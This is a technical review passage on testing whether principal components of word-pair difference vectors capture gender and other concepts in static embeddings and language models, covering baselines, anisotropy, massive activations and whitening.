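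The method works only for some words and layers. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no single unembedding vector, and Park and colleagues had to drop pairs containing such words. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) report in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that, for most language models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, say the framework can't handle ambiguous pairs, and use differences between the model's internal activations instead. Lee and colleagues point out that the framework's theory applies only to the last layer, so it doesn't justify claims about directions in earlier layers.

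Leaving out single pairs would not have caught the formality problem, because each of the three differences in that example has a cosine of at least 0.96 with PC1 of the other two. A harder test leaves out a whole type of word, for instance by computing the direction from pronouns and projecting family terms and names onto it. It should also include pairs that reverse the suspected confound, like "mum" and "father", and pairs that differ only in the confound, like "father" and "dad". The words in the first kind of pair should still project in the right order, and the difference between the words in the second kind should have a projection near zero.

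### What remains after removing the direction

A direction can pass all these tests and still miss much of the concept. Kresin and colleagues removed PC1 from static embeddings, which nearly eliminated direct bias but not bias measured by word associations. Because about 52% of the variance lies outside PC1, they conclude that gender bias isn't limited to one direction.

They did not run the analysis on random or shuffled pairs, so the 52% could also be ordinary noise. They also found that word vectors move further and keep fewer of their neighbours as they remove more components. But removing components computed from random pairs would do some damage too, and without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to gender.

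If the word embedding association test (WEAT) still shows a gender bias after PC1 is removed, that bias is not necessarily leftover gender. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can show a bias for neutral words if its male and female attribute words differ in frequency. The result also depends heavily on which attribute words are used. By this test, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man".

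Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already found leftover gender information by other means. They picked the 500 most male and 500 most female of the neutral words in the Google News embedding, ranked by their original projection onto he minus she. They then clustered these words' vectors from after the 2016 debiasing into two groups, without using labels. The groups matched the original gender for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original gender of 88.9% of them, down from 98.3% before debiasing.

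The reason is that deleting one direction barely changes the similarity between most words. If g is the gender direction, with length one, then removing it from two words w and v changes their dot product from w · v to

w · v − (w · g)(v · g).

The average occupation had a projection of about 0.08, so the dot product of two such words changes by only about 0.006. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

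Whether this leftover information is gender depends partly on how gender is defined. The most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female ones included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sport and childcare would form separate clusters even in an embedding that didn't encode gender. Gonen and Goldberg didn't run the matching control, which would pick the most extreme words along the direction of a random word pair, remove that direction, and measure how well the two groups still separate. If they separated just as well, the 92.5% would reflect how embeddings group topics more than it would reflect gender. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants to stop a program from sorting job applications by gender, because the program could use the topics either way.

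Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the result differently. They proved that, for embeddings like word2vec and GloVe, removing every direction spanned by the differences between defining pairs, not just PC1, is equivalent to training on a text in which a word is associated equally with both members of each pair. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the text's word statistics exactly. It also covers only the defining pairs, so using a handful of them can leave much of the gender information in the embeddings. For example, making "doctor" neutral between "man" and "woman" doesn't make it neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman" unless the two differences are parallel.

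The direction can still be useful. Gonen and Goldberg call it "a great indicator of bias" and object only to treating it as the whole of the bias. Erasing a concept requires finding every direction that carries it, but measuring the concept requires only a direction that varies with it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend measuring gender by projection onto PC1, even though, by their own theorem, removing PC1 alone isn't enough to erase it. They also used projections onto individual gender pairs to compare the associations in a word2vec embedding with those in the Wikipedia text it was trained on. On average, stereotyped words such as "nurse" were more gendered in the embedding than in the text (0.450 against 0.253), while neutral words were about the same (0.119 against 0.125). That result doesn't depend on the directions capturing all of gender, but it would be wrong if they mostly measured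 something else.

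## Does the gender result hold in contextual models?

Most of the comparisons so far used static embeddings, where each pair of words has only one difference vector. In a contextual model such as ELMo, BERT or Llama, the difference changes with the sentence and the layer, so a researcher has to choose the sentences, a layer, a token position and a way of averaging before running PCA. Any of these choices can change the spectrum.

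### From many vectors to one

In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) compared several of these choices in BERT and similar models. They scored each method by how well the cosines between its word vectors matched people's ratings of word similarity. BERT splits many words into pieces and gives each piece a vector, so they had to combine vectors across a word's pieces as well as across the sentences containing it. A plain average worked best for both. Feeding the model a word on its own did much worse, probably because such input is rare in training.

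The best layer depended on the number of sentences per word. With about five, BERT's first layer scored best on all four sets of ratings. With about 500, the third or fourth layer scored best on two of them. Bommasani and colleagues explain that vectors in later layers vary more from sentence to sentence, so they gain more from averaging.

Results from one layer may not hold for another. Bommasani and colleagues measured bias by cosine with PC1 and found that the amount varied greatly between layers. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) computes a separate gender direction for each layer. Token position also matters. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) averages the final-layer vectors of all the tokens in short texts such as "He is" and "She is", so the difference between two texts includes the pronoun's effect on the vector for "is" as well as the difference between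 the pronoun vectors.

### Two experiments on ELMo

The earliest tests used ELMo, which is built on recurrent networks rather than a transformer. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 400 sentences containing a gendered word such as "he" or "she" and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. They subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other. For a sentence like "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", they would subtract the vector for "secretary" in the "he" version from its vector in the "she" version.

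PCA on these differences gave two leading components. Zhao and colleagues projected occupation words from a few other sentences onto them. The first component separated words in male contexts from words in female contexts, and the second put "lawyer" and "developer" in one group and "cashier" and "nurse" in another. They interpreted the first component as gender from the context and the second as the gender of the occupation itself.

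In a static embedding, all these differences would be zero because both copies contain the same occupation word. The experiment measures how much a pronoun's gender affects another word's embedding, which the 2016 test could not measure. The paper is therefore comparing different quantities when it contrasts two components in ELMo with one in GloVe.

Zhao and colleagues found other evidence that the occupation word's vector encodes the pronoun's gender. They trained a nonlinear classifier to predict gender from that vector, and on held-out sentences it was right for 95.1% of male contexts and 80.6% of female ones. With 62 sentences of each gender, that gap is only nine sentences, and both figures are well above chance. But because the classifier was nonlinear, its success doesn't show that the information lies along PC1.

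The interpretation of the second component is harder to defend. Subtraction cancels whatever "nurse" contributes to both copies, including its stereotype, so a stereotype could produce a component only if swapping the pronoun changes "nurse" differently from "lawyer". That is possible, but the plot shows the words themselves, not their differences. Even an arbitrary direction would separate two male-stereotyped words from two female-stereotyped ones a third of the time.

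Zhao and colleagues do not report a comparison with random word pairs. A suitable comparison would swap two words unrelated to gender, such as "old" and "new", and again subtract the two resulting vectors of a third word in the same sentence. It would also have to reuse a few words across many sentences, because the same pronouns recur throughout the gender set.

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, stayed closer to the original test. They sampled news sentences containing a word from the ten gender pairs, replaced that word with its partner, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The other experiment instead kept the occupation word the same and changed its context.

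One component explained most of the variance, although it dominated less than in static embeddings. For random words, Basta and colleagues found a "smooth and gradual decrease". This was an early use of real words as a baseline in a contextual model, but they describe the baseline only as the "representation of random words", without specifying whether they subtracted those words in pairs or whether both words of a pair appeared in the same sentence.

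Repetition could also explain part of the result. Each sentence contributes its own difference, so a common pair enters the analysis many times. Suppose that 60% of the sampled sentences contain "he" or "she", that all differences are equally long, and that he minus she hardly changes between sentences. PC1 then accounts for at least 60% of the variance, even if the other nine pairs point in unrelated directions. Random words that occur once each can't produce this effect, so a fair control would repeat its pairs in the same proportions as the gender list.

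Basta and colleagues suggest that the first component's weaker dominance may mean less bias in ELMo. It could also mean that the differences vary between sentences. They also report that the average absolute cosine between occupations and the gender direction fell from 0.08 in the 2016 embedding to 0.03 in ELMo. But a random direction would give about 0.05 in 300 dimensions and about 0.025 in 1,024, the usual size of an ELMo layer, so part of the drop comes from having more dimensions.

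### Nine pairs in four language models

An and colleagues ran the fullest version of the test on large language models, using four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They left "Mary" and "John" out of the ten original pairs because they planned to check the direction on first names.

For each remaining word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and made copies with its partner swapped in. Both words of a pair therefore had vectors from the same 6,000 contexts, half originally written with each word. They averaged the vectors for the pieces of any word the model had split, averaged over the contexts, and centred each pair on its midpoint before PCA. The published spectra match this description, since they have nine components rather than eight.

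| Pairs and model | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC1 divided by PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 16.8% | 11.2% | 2.4 |
| Gender, Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 21.7% | 12.1% | 1.5 |
| Gender, OLMo-7B | 39.2% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 2.5 |
| Gender, Phi-3.5-mini | 41.9% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 2.5 |
| Random, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.7% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 1.2 |

The paper does not state which layer the vectors came from, which makes the figures hard to compare with other work.

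PC1 is the largest component by a clear margin in three of the models, and by less in Mistral. It explains 32% to 42% of the variance, compared with 60.5% in the Google News embedding. These shares put an upper limit of about 0.32 on the average cosine between gender differences in Llama, compared with 0.56 in Google News. Some of the other 58% to 68% of the variance in the contextual models may also be about gender, so An and colleagues' conclusion that PC1 contains most of the information about gender doesn't follow from its share.

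### One list of random words

The random comparison used a single fixed list of ten pairs, such as "book" and "vase", "sun" and "elephant", and "ice" and "xylophone", and the paper reports its spectrum only for Llama. Ten isotropic vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would give a PC1 share of about 11%, while the random word pairs give almost 18%. Adjusting this baseline from ten pairs to nine, to match the gender list, raises it to about 19%, which is less than half of the 39.9% for gender.

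A single list of random pairs could have an unusually low PC1 share by luck. Suppose that one direction carried 20% of the variance among Llama's averaged word vectors and the rest were spread evenly. Ten random pairs would then have an average PC1 share of about 27%, and a share as low as 17.7% would occur about one time in 25. Nine unrelated pairs would reach 39.9% about one time in 20. Luck would explain the gap only if both happened, and the chance of that is roughly one in 500. Assuming a larger or smaller share for the direction doesn't make it much more likely. Using only one list is therefore a smaller problem than it looks, at least for Llama.

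The choice of words is a bigger problem. The random words are all concrete nouns, while a third of the gender pairs are pronouns. The words in each random pair are also unrelated in meaning, unlike "mother" and "father". In most random pairs, one word is common and the other is rarer, as with "tree" and "jungle" or "dog" and "notebook". If Llama encodes frequency, the random differences may share a frequency direction, which would make the baseline harder to beat.

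The paper also doesn't say which sentences the random words came from. The two words in each gender pair share the same 6,000 contexts, so the topics of those sentences largely cancel in the difference. If "river" came from sentences about geography and "pencil" from sentences about drawing, their difference would include the contrast between those topics. Across ten random pairs, these contrasts would probably point in ten different directions and spread the variance more evenly across the principal components. Swapping each word into its partner's sentences would avoid this but create nonsensical sentences, such as "The pencil flows into the sea." Neither control quite matches the gender pairs, whose words usually fit into each other's sentences.

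A spectrum from random word pairs is most needed for Mistral, because its second component is more than two-thirds the size of its first. Llama's random-pair result can't replace it, since the two models may differ in how unevenly their vectors vary.

### First names as a check

To test whether PC1 represents gender, An and colleagues collected 470 first names and averaged each name's vector over a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences. They trained classifiers to predict whether most people with each name were women, using either the whole vector or just its projection onto one direction. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the 30% of names they held out, averaged over five splits.

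| Model | Whole vector | PC1 | PC2 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

Always guessing "female" would be right for about 54% of the names. PC1 does much better in every model, even though no names were used to compute it. The random direction stays near chance. It apparently comes from the same ten random pairs, so this comparison covers all four models. Separating names by gender is stronger evidence that a direction captures the intended concept than explaining a large share of the variance.

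In OLMo and Phi, the projection onto PC1 alone predicts gender better than the whole vector does. The classifiers trained on the whole vector could easily have fitted noise, because they had only about 330 training names and thousands of numbers per name. Better classifiers might find gender information that PC1 misses, so the result doesn't show that all of it lies along PC1.

An and colleagues suggested, based on Mistral's spectrum, that its top two components together might capture gender better. The name test doesn't support this, as the average of the two components scored only 51.8%. But averaging is a poor way to combine them because their signs are arbitrary, and flipping one sign rotates the average by 90 degrees. Giving the classifier both projections separately would have been a fairer test.

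A larger PC1 share does not reliably mean a better gender direction. Phi has the largest share, but the correlation between its projections and the real proportion of women with each name is only 0.44. OLMo has a slightly smaller share and a correlation of 0.68. The correlation is 0.65 for Llama and 0.40 for Mistral. Four models are too few to establish a pattern between PC1 share and correlation.

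An and colleagues then compared the projections with the models' behaviour. They put each name into biographies from 28 occupations and asked the model to identify the occupation. Each model received more than 3.5 million prompts. For each occupation, they measured how strongly accuracy depended on the name's gender and how strongly the probability of the correct answer depended on the name's projection onto PC1. The rank correlation between these two measures across occupations was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi.

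The two correlations still differed widely for some occupations. For nurses, Llama's accuracy correlated with the femininity of the name (0.66), but the probability of the correct answer correlated only weakly with the projection (0.12). For professors, accuracy was almost unrelated to the name's gender (0.04), while the probability had a correlation of −0.50 with the projection. The researchers never changed the vectors along PC1 to see whether the answers changed, so the results show an association but don't establish that the models use this direction.

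### What averaging removes

Averaging over 6,000 contexts makes the test much more like the static one. In a static embedding, the uncentred matrix was mmᵀ + C, where m is the mean difference and C is the variation between pairs. Individual sentences add a third term, S, which is the variation in each pair's difference across sentences. Averaging each pair over K independent sentences before PCA divides S by K, so using 6,000 contexts almost eliminates it.

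Suppose m contributes 1 unit of squared length, C contributes 2 and S contributes 9, with C and S both spread thinly over many directions. PC1 then has about a third of the variance after averaging, which is close to the shares for gender in the four models, and only about a twelfth in individual sentences. The shared direction is the same in both cases, and PCA could still find it with enough sentences. But if S has much more than 1 unit along some other direction, PC1 for individual sentences will point along that direction instead.

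S can be large for single words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured how much of the variance in a word's vectors is explained by their first principal component. To correct for anisotropy, it subtracted the share that PC1 explains for randomly sampled words. On average, less than 5% remained in any layer of ELMo, BERT or GPT-2. A gender difference probably varies less, because paired words in the same sentence share much of their context. But these results make it risky to assume that a direction found from averages will dominate in single occurrences.

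Averaged vectors are also good static embeddings. When averaged over enough sentences, the vectors that Bommasani and colleagues extracted from BERT outperformed word2vec and GloVe on word similarity. The result from the four language models is therefore best understood as a successful static test on vectors extracted from contextual models. Such a test is enough for comparing words in general, but a tool that monitors or changes a model while it processes a sentence has to work on single occurrences of a word.

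Basta and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering experiment with ELMo, taking each word's vector from one random sentence. Clusters matched the words' original gender associations 70.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the Google News embedding. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the words correctly predicted the gender association of 85.6% of 4,000 others. Vectors from single occurrences therefore seem to retain gender information, although it no longer dominates the variation enough for clustering to recover it well.

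An and colleagues also projected names from short prompts that use the same name twice, with an occupation mentioned in between. Among names with a similar proportion of women, the second use moved further towards the female end when the occupation was stereotypically female than when it was stereotypically male. The direction from averaged words therefore responds to gender cues in context, so a name has no fixed position along it.

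Katsarou, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Shanahan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Contextualized Embeddings*, compared "she" and "he" in 149 sentences using the T5 model. In its large version, the distance between the two vectors averaged 2.79 (standard deviation 0.22), and the angle between them averaged 0.68 radians (standard deviation 0.04). They took this small spread as a sign of a stable gender direction. But if both vectors rotate together, the difference between them can change direction while their distance and angle stay the same. Cosines between the 149 differences would have tested stability directly, though with only one word pair they still couldn't separate gender from other differences between "she" and "he".

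*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) uses a better design for single occurrences, although it doesn't use PCA. It trains a linear classifier to separate female from male words, using Dutch BERT embeddings of up to 200 occurrences of each word in 60 gendered pairs. All occurrences of a word go into either the training set or the test set, so the classifier can't succeed just by recognising words from training. The same rule would help with PC1, because testing familiar words in new sentences shows only whether the direction is stable across contexts, not whether it extends to words outside the list.

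## Why do transformer representations complicate the comparison?

PCA ranks directions by variance, and the variance in transformer representations is very uneven across directions. If a few directions carry much of the variance for all words, any list of word pairs can produce a dominant PC1. If a concept lies along directions with little variance, PC1 can miss it even though the model represents it clearly.

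### A shared offset or a stretched space?

The first problem is usually called anisotropy, but the most common measures of it mainly detect something harmless. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two of these measures: the average cosine between randomly paired vectors, and the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Values near one mean that all the vectors point in roughly the same direction.

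Subtracting one embedding from another removes such a shared offset. If the vectors have similar lengths and an average cosine of 0.99, the average vector accounts for about 99% of their squared length, but it cancels in every difference. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average over 100 baseline words when extracting concept vectors from Gemma 3, because the part that all words share would otherwise dominate the cosines. The test depends on how evenly the remaining part spreads over the directions.

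*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured both properties in 21 models. It used token vectors from sentences in ten languages and counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance after centring. The table shows results for five of the models, mostly at the layer where a model mixes its languages most.

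| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same average cosine, but capturing 98% of the variance takes most of the dimensions in OPT and only two in Qwen3. The method always keeps at least two components, so a single one may capture nearly all of the variance in Qwen3.

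If two components hold 98% of the variance, the larger holds at least 49%. Differences between randomly paired vectors have the same variance shares as the vectors themselves, so a long list of random token pairs from such a layer would also have a PC1 share of at least 49%. An and colleagues found a smaller share, 39.9%, for gender pairs in Llama. Their random pairs reached only 17.7%, so not all transformer vectors are as concentrated as those in Qwen3. A few unusual tokens may cause the concentration in Qwen3.

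### Very large activations

In many transformers, a few tokens have vectors hundreds or thousands of times longer than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe how these "massive activations" arise in Llama and Qwen models. An early layer writes huge values into a few coordinates of certain tokens' vectors, the middle layers pass them on, and one of the last layers cancels them. In Qwen3-8B they last from about layer 7 to layer 35 of 36. The affected tokens are mainly the first token of a text and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. In seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered massive activations when they came first in a text, but they rarely did so later.

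The direction of these vectors hardly varies either. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B texts from several tasks. Once the massive activation had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for every text and kept that direction through the later layers.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one vector much longer than the rest is enough to produce a dominant component. If that vector has squared length M and the squared lengths of the others add up to R, the uncentred PC1 accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, because PC1 captures at least as much as any other direction and the long vector's own direction captures at least M. When they prevented Llama 3 8B from building up its massive activation, the vectors no longer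 collapsed onto one direction. They studied all the tokens in a text, but the inequality holds for any set of vectors, including differences. If one of ten differences is 100 times as long as each of the others, PC1 accounts for at least 99.9% of the total.

This could explain why Qwen3 and SmolLM3 need only two components. If one token in thirty carries an extra vector 100 times as long as the typical deviation of the other tokens, a single direction has 99.7% of the variance. Another result from Holmström and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained linear classifiers to identify a token's language. In the middle layers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3, classifiers using the top components performed at chance, while those using the discarded components were 96% to 99% accurate. We wouldn't expect components that mostly separate first tokens and delimiters from everything else to distinguish languages.

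In such a layer, the random-pair baseline would vary widely between lists. A difference contains the massive activation when exactly one of its two tokens has it, which happens for 6% of pairs in this example. About half of all ten-pair lists would include such a pair and have a PC1 share near 100%, while the rest would have ordinary shares. The average over many lists would therefore not be typical of either group.

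A concept list can have the same problem. Qwen3 doesn't add a start marker to its input, so a word entered on its own occupies the first position. If the word is a single token, its vector consists mostly of the massive activation. If its partner is split into two tokens and the researcher averages their vectors, the average contains only half of that activation. The difference between the two words is then about half a massive activation, and PC1 reflects how many tokens a word has.

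Averaging over sentences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If one word begins 2% of its sentences and its partner begins 1%, their averages still differ by 1% of the massive activation. If that activation is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary vector, this difference is ten times as long as an ordinary vector. Using the same sentences for both words, as An and colleagues did with their gender pairs, puts the words in the same positions and should cancel most of the difference.

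Not every model has massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding a normalisation step lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without making the model worse at predicting text. A further change to the normalisation lowered it to 92. Researchers therefore need to check each model and layer instead of assuming that a published result applies.

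### Outlier dimensions and word frequency

Outlier dimensions are single coordinates with extreme values for most tokens, whereas massive activations affect only a few tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They ranked all the activations in the layer by absolute size and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%. They found between 4 and 38 outliers in each model, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

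A coordinate that meets this definition affects the test only if its value also varies a lot between words, which the median doesn't show. If its value is 50 for every word, for example, it cancels in every difference.

In most of the models, these coordinates vary with word frequency, but which word's frequency matters depends on the vectors used. In the last layer's activations, many outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the token the model predicts next, not the one it has just read. "She" and "he" in the same sentence have similar continuations, so subtracting their activations should largely cancel this effect. In the output vocabulary matrix, whose rows are the unembedding vectors that Park and colleagues tested, the same coordinates correlate with the frequency of the token itself. Subtracting the row for "she" from the row for "he" would therefore keep the frequency gap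 between the words. Macocco and colleagues also cite earlier work on BERT in which extreme coordinates in the hidden layers grew with the frequency of the input word, though less so in later layers.

Anisotropy is a much bigger problem in some models than in others. By the measure in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B has the most anisotropic token embeddings of six recent models, about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the model ranked second.

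### An example with one dominant coordinate

Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates. The first is unrelated to gender and has a standard deviation of 15 across the vocabulary. The second encodes gender and has a standard deviation of 1. Four gender pairs have the invented differences (9, 2), (−6, 2), (3, 2) and (−6, 2), which are identical on the gender coordinate but vary on the first. Four random pairs have the differences (30, 1), (30, −1), (15, 2) and (−15, 2).

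Without centring, the squared gender differences sum to 162 along the first coordinate and 16 along the second. PC1 therefore runs along the first coordinate and accounts for 162/178 of the total. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the vocabulary. The gender differences become (0.6, 2), (−0.4, 2), (0.2, 2) and (−0.4, 2), and the sums change to 0.72 and 16.

| Pairs | PC1 share before | Direction before | PC1 share after | Direction after |
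|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91% | First coordinate | 96% | Gender |
| Random | 99.6% | First coordinate | 50% | None preferred |

Before standardising, the gender pairs have a dominant first component, which someone who looked only at those pairs might call gender. Comparing them with the random pairs shows that this would be a mistake, but it also makes it look as if the gender pairs share nothing. After standardising, the first component explains clearly more of the variance for the gender pairs than for the random pairs, where it explains 50%, the minimum possible in two dimensions.

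The mean difference of the gender pairs is (0, 2), which lies entirely along the gender coordinate even before standardising. In real data, the values on the first coordinate would cancel only approximately, and with ten pairs the remainder might be sizeable.

The standard deviations have to come from the vocabulary or another large set of words. The second coordinate is always 2 in the gender list, so its standard deviation there is zero and we can't divide by it. In a real list, the second coordinate would vary slightly. A routine that subtracts the list's own average before dividing would then remove the shared gender difference and magnify the small variations that remain.

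### Concepts in low-variance directions

The second mistake is to look for a concept among the leading components when it lies elsewhere. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) provide the broadest evidence that this happens in *Concepts Whisper*. They studied 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 27 concepts from the word pairs of Park and colleagues, including verb forms, grammatical contrasts and translations. For each concept, they computed the mean difference between the paired words' final-layer activations.

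They then compared each concept direction with the model's output vocabulary matrix. They found the principal directions of that matrix, ordered them from high to low variance, and measured how much of the concept direction's squared length lay along each. Their score is zero if the squared length is distributed in proportion to the variance, positive if more of it lies along high-variance directions than that, and negative if more lies along low-variance ones.

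Concept directions had an average score of −0.282, and the score was negative in all 17 models. Random directions also score negative, between −0.16 and −0.28 depending on the model, because they spread their length evenly over all the directions, most of which have little variance. The fairer comparison is therefore with random directions in the same model. Concept directions leaned further towards low variance than these in 13 of the 17 models, all except the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The average difference across all 17 models was 0.082.

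Another of their measures gives a better sense of the size of the difference. They added directions in order of decreasing variance until these accounted for half of a vector's squared length, then recorded the share of the matrix's variance that these directions covered. This share averaged 93% for concept directions and 76% for random ones. In Qwen3-8B it was almost 100% for concept directions, so the high-variance directions accounted for less than half of a typical concept direction's squared length. In OLMoE the order was reversed, with 62% for concept directions and 74% for random ones.

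Subtracting paired words might itself cause this pattern, by cancelling whatever the two words share along high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore tried two methods that don't subtract. One used features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into many simpler parts, and the other used linear classifiers. Both again gave negative scores, from −0.167 to −0.276, but these are within the range for random directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175. These checks therefore add little to the main result.

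The random directions also came from a random number generator, like the random vectors of 2016, so they don't show whether concept pairs differ from other word pairs. The mean difference of fifty arbitrary pairs of activations might lean towards low-variance directions just as much, and testing that would require real words.

Acharya and colleagues did make this comparison for the rows of the vocabulary matrix, using 1,000 random token pairs in each of four models. The results had the opposite sign from those for the activations.

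| Model | Random pairs | Concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −0.117 | +0.073 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 |

Differences between concept pairs tended to align with high-variance directions, while those between random pairs tended slightly away from them. Random pairs should score about zero, since the variance of their differences is distributed across directions in the same way as the vocabulary's. They probably scored slightly below zero because the matrix was not centred, so its variance includes the average vector, which cancels in every difference. If the average vector accounted for a fifth of the matrix's total variance, random pairs would score about −0.1.

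These results suggest that a concept can avoid the vocabulary's leading directions, but they don't show that PC1 of the concept's difference vectors would miss it. *Concepts Whisper* reports the spectrum of the vocabulary matrix, not of the differences or the activations. Suppose all the pairs differ by the same vector, which lies along the direction in which the vocabulary varies least. The uncentred PC1 of the differences still lies exactly along that vector and accounts for 100% of the variance. PC1 misses the concept only if the differences also vary strongly from pair to pair along some other direction, as in the two-coordinate example.

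The finding is a bigger problem for researchers who run PCA on the word vectors themselves, or who keep only the top components before looking for a concept. The leading directions might instead contain information about parts of speech. In six of eight models, a classifier identified parts of speech in English text better from the top 10% of directions than from the bottom 10%, although the gap was at most about five percentage points and the two Qwen2.5 models showed the reverse. In four of five models, pushing activations along a concept's high-variance part disrupted the model's predictions more than pushing along its low-variance part.

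### Training order outside the leading components

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) give a clearer example of a direction that a linear classifier can find but PCA misses. It is clearer because they ran PCA on the activations themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about famous people in sequence, with every name replaced by a made-up alias. They then asked the model about the aliases and recorded its activations. A linear classifier could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases left out of the classifier's training. The activations therefore encode roughly when the model learned about each person.

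In a similar model trained in two stages, PCA on all the activations at one layer did not reveal this. PC1 explained less than 7% of the variance, the first ten components together explained less than 30%, and the two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the first two components.

A classifier can easily separate two groups along a direction with very little variance, because the groups need to be far apart only relative to their spread along that direction. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, 90% accuracy requires their averages to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart. If the model's 2,048 dimensions otherwise had equal variance, the separating direction would have about 0.13% of the total. The first principal component would miss it if even a few other directions varied more.

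The share of variance that PC1 explains depends heavily on which vectors are analyzed. In the same work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the six stages and ran PCA on the six averages. PC1 explained 72% of the variance and PC2 explained 10.4%, but the plane of these two components contained only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. Averaging had removed nearly all the variation between aliases, just as averaging a word's vectors over thousands of sentences removes the variation between contexts. A PC1 share of 72% therefore doesn't mean that the direction is prominent in any single activation.

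A random walk of six points would have an average PC1 share of about 64%, with 17% for PC2, so 72% is also not far above what a sequence can produce by chance. The averages from four separate training runs, with different aliases and test questions, fell in the correct order along the same axis, which is better evidence for a real direction.

### What the remedies cost

Standardising corrects single coordinates with unusual variance, but it can't correct a direction that runs across several coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Standardising leaves them unchanged, and the diagonal between them still has 95% of their total variance. Standardising also works badly for massive activations. If one token in thirty has a value of 1,000 and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 180, so dividing by it makes the coordinate's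 values tiny for ordinary tokens. Leaving out the first token and the delimiters works better.

Whitening, which Park and colleagues used in their held-out test, also corrects for high-variance directions that don't line up with the coordinate axes. It multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the vocabulary's covariance matrix, and brings the chance level for PC1 close to that of isotropic noise. But it gives every direction the same weight, including those in which words differ only by noise. If a model used 500 of its 4,096 directions for meaningful differences and the rest held only a little noise, that noise would make up 88% of the squared length of a typical random difference after whitening, however small it was before.

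Whitening increases squared lengths along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, relative to the direction with the largest, by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For the vocabulary matrices in *Concepts Whisper*, this ratio ranges from 2,600 in Qwen3-0.6B to 284,000 in Mistral-7B. Adding a constant to every eigenvalue limits the effect, but the result then depends on the constant.

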